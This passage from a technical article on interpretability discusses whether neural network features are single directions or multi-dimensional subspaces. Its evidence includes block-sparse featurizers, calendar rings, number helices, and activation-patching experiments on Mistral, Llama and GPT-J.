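For a real model, Fel and colleagues used the last layer of DINOv3, which represents each small patch of an image as a 768-dimensional vector. Larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so they instead compared description length, which is the number of bits needed to record which blocks are active, their coordinates and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance because image classification and segmentation performance barely dropped at that level.

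Recording which units are active takes far fewer bits with blocks. Picking out 8 of 4,096 blocks takes 81 bits, while picking out 32 of 16,384 separate latents takes 330 bits, although both give 32 active coordinates. The Grassmannian version gave its shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and every setting gave a shorter description than the SAE with the same number of units.

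That comparison is slightly uneven because a featurizer with blocks of four has four times as many directions and active coordinates as an SAE with the same number of units. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, and a block size of one is equivalent to an SAE with signed strengths. The researchers say that the minima were shallow and that only the general direction of the effect is reliable.

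They then asked how many dimensions each block uses, measured by its stable rank. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. For a block's coordinates, measured from their mean, this equals the total variance divided by the variance along the main axis. A block that uses one line has a stable rank of 1, and a block that uses b dimensions equally has a stable rank of b. Variances of 4, 2 and 2 give 8/4 = 2. (An appendix applies the formula to the covariance matrix, which squares the variances first and would give 1.5.)

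The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks of size 16. Fel, Kowal and Byun add in a less technical account of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that blocks of this size rarely exceed a stable rank of 4. They conclude that most concepts in these vision models have two to four dimensions, perhaps because images are projections of three-dimensional scenes.

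This conclusion depends heavily on the measure. The researchers also computed the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the variances, which gives more weight to small dimensions. At size 16, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks had an effective rank of about 60% to 66% of the maximum, or roughly 10 dimensions, compared with under 3 for group lasso blocks. The two measures can easily differ. If one axis has a third of the variance and 15 others share the rest equally, the stable rank is 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. Much of the variance in the small dimensions could be noise or interference, but the stable rank can't show whether it is.

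### Whether blocks presuppose the answer

A featurizer built from blocks will return blocks, just as an SAE returns directions. All its blocks have the same size, so training never compares the penalty for one two-dimensional unit with the penalty for two one-dimensional ones. Stable rank is a reasonable check because a block could in principle use only one of its dimensions, but training does little to encourage this. If a four-dimensional block represents a one-dimensional feature, its other three dimensions can reduce the error by representing something else.

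This encourages false merges. Features that often occur together, such as latitude and longitude, can share a block and use one of the k places instead of two. Features that never occur together can also share a block without using more places, because each still needs only one when it is active. Training the same featurizers on data with only one-dimensional features could provide an estimate of the size of this effect. If the resulting blocks also had a stable rank near 3, the DINOv3 result would be weak evidence about the model.

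Stable rank can't replace the reducibility tests either, because it is 2 for a circle, for a map with independent coordinates of equal variance, and for a symmetrical cross made from two exclusive features. The separability test would split the map, and the mixture test would split the cross. One could run both tests on each block's contributions, since a block already defines a point cloud.

One block would probably count as irreducible. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, earlier researchers had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that is active for every orientation. As the curve in the image turns through a full circle, the block's contribution traces one loop in one plane, two in another and three in a third. These planes contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. When the researchers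 replaced the input with a plain circle plus noise, the second and third planes each contained only 0.04% of the variance, so the extra loops come from the network. All the coordinates depend on the same angle, so no rotation would make them independent, and the path they trace has no straight section to split off. But the test images were synthetic and varied only in orientation. For curves in natural photographs, the same block might also contain something separable.

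Other evidence is harder to interpret. Blocks detected image classes better than single SAE latents did, but the researchers used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block for each class, and did no such fitting for the SAE latents. In another experiment, the length of one block's coordinate vector followed the brightness of a computer-generated scene as the sun moved. A single direction could also represent brightness, so that result alone doesn't require a subspace.

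### Circles from word statistics

Neither proposal explains why months form a ring in calendar order. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* draws on work by Karkada and colleagues (2026), who attribute such shapes to symmetries in language data.

For example, suppose the similarity between the contexts in which two months appear depends only on how far apart they are in the year. It is 1 for the same month, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 for months two apart and 0 for the rest. Each row in a table of these similarities is the previous row shifted by one place, so the eigenvectors are a constant and sine and cosine waves around the year. The constant has an eigenvalue of 2.40, the pair of waves with one cycle per year has 2.07, and the pair with two cycles has 1.30. A network that kept only the three largest components would place the months on a circle, with the constant as a shared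 offset. With two more dimensions, it would add a loop that goes around twice per year, like the additional loops in the curve block.

Real text is only roughly symmetrical, since some months are mentioned more often than others and "May" is also a verb. Even so, the argument makes a ring weaker evidence of a single feature, because compressing the statistics of twelve separate words could produce the ring whether or not any later layer uses it as a whole.

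It is also a problem for the atomic theory. The postulate requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, so if K is at least 6, the twelve month directions must span twelve dimensions. If the network had compressed the months into three dimensions, their directions would violate the postulate. But if each month kept enough of its own variance outside the circle, the directions could satisfy the postulate and still form a ring in a PCA plot.

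### What would distinguish the two

Several measurements could separate the hypotheses, at least for features with a continuous range of values.

| Measurement | If the units are directions | If the units are subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions spanned by the twelve month latents | Twelve, none of them negligible | About three, or a few more with additional loops |
| Latents for the year as an SAE grows | The number levels off | The number keeps rising |
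| Latents with no match in another SAE | Mostly rare concepts | Different directions within the same subspaces |
| A text that mentions both January and July | Both months can be read from it | The ring gives only one position |
| Reducibility tests on learned blocks | Most blocks split | Most blocks resist both splits |

The third row concerns the known problem that SAEs differing only in their random starting values often learn different features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* suggests that these SAEs may be dividing the same shapes in different places. Peng and colleagues attribute such differences to dictionaries that are too small to include the rarer features. Their finding that common features persist more often fits their explanation better than the first one, since a larger SAE should split a common continuous feature into more tiles. The fourth row applies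 to embeddings of whole texts. In a model that holds one vector per token, the two months would mostly occupy separate positions anyway.

None of these measurements gives a clear answer for a feature with a few fixed values. The number of latents for the days could stay at seven under either hypothesis, and the latents' directions could span a plane or seven dimensions.

The existing evidence also comes from very different models. The tests of the atomic theory used text embeddings, and the researchers name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step. The evidence for blocks comes from image models, whose inputs vary continuously in orientation, position and lighting. Fel and colleagues themselves suspect that block sparsity in its present form would suit language poorly, so each hypothesis might be right for the models its proponents tested. Training both kinds of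 dictionary on the same activations, with equal numbers of directions and active coordinates, would allow a fairer comparison than any published so far.

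## Testing whether the model uses the cluster as one unit

A point cloud shows where a network's activations lie, but not what the network computes from them. GPT-2 small has rings for days and months, yet it can hardly do calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues tested it, it solved 8 of 49 problems about days and 10 of 144 about months, while random guessing would solve about 7 and 12. Both indices would give the same scores to two models with the same ring, even if the models used it very differently.

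Similarly, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes that the texts on which a single latent fires don't establish that it affects the output, and that changing a latent can have effects those texts would not suggest. To show that a model uses something, researchers need to intervene by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their main definitions are "purely statistical".

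### A definition based on interventions

The alternative definition in the appendix to their paper starts from a set of prompts and a function h that extracts the answer from the model's output, such as the day with the highest score. Let x and x′ be the activation vectors for two prompts, P a projection onto a subspace, and M the rest of the model. The subspace is a representation space if swapping this part alone always produces the second prompt's answer:

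h(M(x − Px + Px′)) = h(M(x′))

The whole activation space always meets this condition, so the interesting case is the smallest subspace that does. A representation space is minimal if no other has fewer dimensions. It is reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, whose separate effects add up to the same answer:

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

Under a literal reading of the definition, a minimal space can never be reducible, because each part would itself be a representation space with fewer dimensions. Suppose a model needs both latitude and longitude to name the nearest city. Replacing only one place's latitude with another's would not make the model name the second place's city, so the pair would count as irreducible even if the model processed the two coordinates separately. A looser reading would require only that the effects of swapping the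 parts add up.

Engels and colleagues didn't make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, and they wanted to search for features without choosing tasks first. The result can also differ between tasks. If one axis of the ring of days points midway between Saturday and Sunday, both have a value of 0.90 on it and no other day exceeds 0.22. A model could use this coordinate alone to tell whether a day falls on the weekend, but not to name the following day, because Monday and Friday have the same value.

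### Calendar arithmetic

Each calendar problem has a short introductory sentence followed by a prompt of the form "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". The problems combine every starting day with durations of one to seven days, and every starting month with durations of one to twelve months.

| Model | Days (out of 49) | Months (out of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
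| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

Mistral and Llama failed at plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), although the weekday task is mathematically equivalent.

Of Mistral's 18 wrong answers about days, 13 are one day too early, and of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 are one month too early. Mistral could make these mistakes by moving along an ordered ring and stopping slightly short, or by counting the starting day or month as the first, which doesn't require a ring. Llama's mistakes about days follow a different pattern, since 18 of the 20 are "Tuesday" or "Thursday".

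### Replacing the position on the ring

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the ring controls the answer. They used a form of activation patching, which replaces part of the activations in one run with values that belong to another. For one layer at a time, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect the activation vectors at the starting day and project them onto their five leading principal components.
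2. Fit a "circular probe", a linear map from these five numbers to a point on a circle, with the days evenly spaced in calendar order.
3. Replace the prompt's position on the circle with the ideal position of another day.
4. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that the model can't read the original day from other directions.
5. Run the remaining layers and subtract the new day's answer score from the original answer's score. The scores are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. A more negative difference means a stronger effect.

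If x̄ is the average vector, W the projection onto the five components, Q the probe and c′ the new point on the circle, the modified vector is

x* = x̄ + WᵀQ⁺(c′ − QWx̄)

where Q⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Q, which maps points on the circle back to the five components. (The published formula subtracts x̄ itself from the two-dimensional point, which is presumably a slip.) With six alternative days or eleven alternative months for each problem, this gives 294 and 1,584 interventions.

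In the early layers of both models, changing only the position on the circle had almost as large an effect as replacing the whole vector. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token. It was usually larger than the effect of swapping all five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the component swap left the rest of the vector unchanged, which could leave traces of the original day.

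Moving the activation along the ring is therefore enough to change the answer, at least on average. But the experiment moves it only between the seven standard positions. If the model had seven separate day features packed into the plane, the same move would switch one off and another on, which could also change the answer.

To see what happens elsewhere, the researchers tried 21 radii and 100 angles in layer 5 of Mistral and recorded the day with the highest score for each combination. They concluded that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle. But seven separate detectors could produce nearly the same map. With the bias of −0.7 from the earlier example, the detector nearest in angle would be the most active at every radius above 0.78. The maps would differ only closer to the centre, where some or all positions would activate no detector.

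They also looked for a circle representing the answer. They took the model's representation at the last token and removed everything a linear regression could predict from the starting day and the duration taken separately. In layer 25 of Mistral, the remaining variation formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. Further tests indicated that the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, compute the answer, and that attention heads only move information between tokens. The researchers suggest that these blocks may use a trigonometric method, but didn't identify it.

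### The plane found by clustering

Engels and colleagues fitted the circular probe to labelled prompts, so its plane might not match the one the clustering search found in Mistral's SAE. They therefore repeated the experiment with the SAE's plane. They fitted both probes at layer 8 and also applied them at neighbouring layers.

| Layer of the intervention | Probe fitted to five principal components | Probe fitted within the SAE plane |
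|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.58 | −2.01 |
| 6 | 0.029 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the SAE plane had 78% of the fitted probe's effect. At layer 6, the fitted probe stopped working, while the SAE plane worked slightly better than it had at layer 8. The researchers take this as a hint that the SAE found a truer feature, or at least a more robust one.

The difference may also come from how the probes were fitted. A probe with five inputs, unlike one confined to a plane, has spare dimensions that it can use to cancel unrelated variation, such as the duration in the prompt, and this cancellation may fail at another layer. Either way, this is the most direct evidence that the cluster itself matters for behaviour, although it covers only one task in one model.

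### Steering between values

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* provides later evidence from Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged the activations for each value of a concept and steered the model in small steps from one average to the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of possible answers changed smoothly. The same happened when the model described temperatures or named colours from their hexadecimal codes.

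This shows that the differences between the averages affect the output, but smooth change is weak evidence for a single feature. If Wednesday and Thursday were separate features, moving in a straight line from one to the other would also gradually weaken the first and strengthen the second. Steering from Tuesday to Thursday would be more informative. On a flat ring, the midpoint lies in Wednesday's direction at 62% of the radius, so "Wednesday" should become more likely on the way. If the days were separate features in perpendicular directions, the midpoint would be half Tuesday and half Thursday, and there would be no reason to expect "Wednesday" to become more likely.

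### Number helices

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled each number's activation vector as a generalised helix, combining a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 share one position.

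They first ran the model on a problem with a different first number. They then replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's prediction for the original number and measured how much the original answer's score rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J. The helix, the principal components and the polynomial each have nine terms.

| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
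|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the whole vector's effect. A helix fitted after shuffling the numbers had no causal effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having enough terms to fit any arrangement. None of the baselines in the calendar experiments tests this. Shuffling the days would be a useful test, because a probe with five inputs might also fit some shuffled orders of seven days.

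Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector, which shows that the model needs the helix for addition. The calendar experiments don't show that the model needs the ring. The weaker results in the last three rows suggest that other tasks depend on additional structure.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, like turning the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn that helix into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the trigonometric step, and the evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

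The helix is less clearly one unit. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is off by 10 in about 74% of cases. Changing a number by 10 does not change its position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the parts that encode the last digit can work correctly while the rest fails. Neurons that respond mainly to one period also tend to raise and lower the scores of possible answers in a pattern with the same period. These findings suggest that several circles work in parallel, though each circle could still be a unit.

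### Character counts

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out the current line's length in characters. It represents this count on a curve, and each latent covers a stretch of the curve. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to compare the count with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues supported this account with interventions and with "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting. This is better evidence than smooth steering that the model uses the curve as one unit, because the comparison uses the order of positions along the whole curve.

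A curve can affect the output even if the model has other ways to reach the answer. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a similar helix of character counts at layer 5 had little effect on line breaks within the main range of widths, but that errors grew as the lines got wider. This may be because other directions carry the count at common widths. Researchers who tested only those widths might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the helix.

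### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested how far a good geometric match can be trusted. Bal trained a small network that represented 22 synthetic features in eight dimensions, and trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations. For each feature, he took the latent with the most similar direction and checked whether it fired when only that feature was present. He also measured the effects of switching the latent off and forcing it on. He calls a latent that never fires for its feature "causally inert".

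In a deliberately poor SAE, this was true for 17 of the 22 matches. The abstract describes this 77% as a share of the features that met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. That is misleading, because only about 11% of features met the standard in SAEs with these settings, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having done so. When Bal repeated the audit with a fully deterministic procedure, 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE had inert latents, as did 2 of 22 in a good one. The large change in how many features met the standard suggests that the exact rates depend heavily on the training run.

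In both cases in the good SAE, the latent matched its feature with a cosine similarity above 0.999, ignoring the sign. The network had stored two features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned one latent for the line. ReLU lets the latent fire for only one of the two features. Switching the latent off therefore had no effect on the other feature, but pushing the activation in the latent's negative direction produced it. In one case, this push changed the target feature 310 times as much as it changed the other features on average.

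Switching a latent off and steering with it can thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same direction. For a cluster, researchers should remove its subspace to see whether the model needs it, and set the position within it to see whether this controls the model's answer. Bal also audited an SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. Only seven passed a lower standard of 0.5, and one of their latents was inert. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how often latents are inert.

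### Whether the two coordinates could work separately

The calendar experiments show that the ring's plane is sufficient to change the answer. They don't show that the model needs to use its two coordinates together. Suppose the model adds days by rotation. If (a, b) is the starting day's position and β is the duration as an angle, the score for a day at angle γ could be

a cos(γ − β) + b sin(γ − β)

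For any starting day on the ring, this sum is highest for the correct answer. One group of neurons could compute the first term from a and another could compute the second from b, with the results combined only when the model adds up the scores. If they did, even this standard example of a ring used as a whole would be reducible on the looser reading of the intervention-based definition. Swapping positions and sweeping over the plane would give the same results whether or not separate neurons computed the two terms.

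The experiments also don't show that the model needs both dimensions of the plane. If the ring has radius 1, there is an axis along which the seven days are all at least 0.19 apart, so a model could identify the day from a single coordinate.

A more direct experiment would change the coordinates one at a time:

1. Choose a pair of perpendicular axes in the SAE plane.
2. For two starting days at (a, b) and (a′, b′), run the model with the first coordinate swapped, the second swapped, both swapped and neither swapped.
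3. Record the scores s of all seven answers and calculate s(a′, b′) − s(a′, b) − s(a, b′) + s(a, b) for each. This interaction is zero if the coordinates contribute separately.
4. Repeat for other pairs of days, durations and axes.
5. Measure which direction in the plane each later neuron responds to most strongly, and swap the coordinates only in the input to selected neurons.

Suppose the first axis passes through Monday, and Monday's coordinates are replaced with Thursday's. The interaction is zero for a linear readout of Thursday, but 0.19 for a Thursday detector with a bias of −0.7. The detector outputs 0.30 when both coordinates are replaced, 0.11 when only the first is replaced, and 0 otherwise.

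| How the model uses the plane | Interaction | Directions that later neurons read |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate coordinates | Zero for at least one pair of axes | Two, at right angles |
| One angle, read linearly | Zero for every pair of axes | Many, with no preferred pair |
| Seven detectors with thresholds | Not zero for all answers on any pair of axes | Seven, one for each day |

The first two rows can have the same interactions, so the neurons' directions are needed to tell them apart. The experiment also needs a control, because swapping one coordinate usually moves the activation off the ring, where the model may behave unpredictably. A plane for latitude and longitude could serve as the control. If the model uses those coordinates separately, swapping the latitude should change answers about which of two cities is further north but not about which is further east.

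Some of the necessary data may already exist. Engels and colleagues swept the whole plane but kept only the highest-scoring day, so recording all seven scores would be enough to calculate the interactions for any pair of axes. For numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted phases to thousands of neurons in GPT-J, showing where on each circle a neuron responds most strongly. If these phases formed two groups a quarter-turn apart, that would favour separate coordinates, while an even spread would favour using the circle as a whole.
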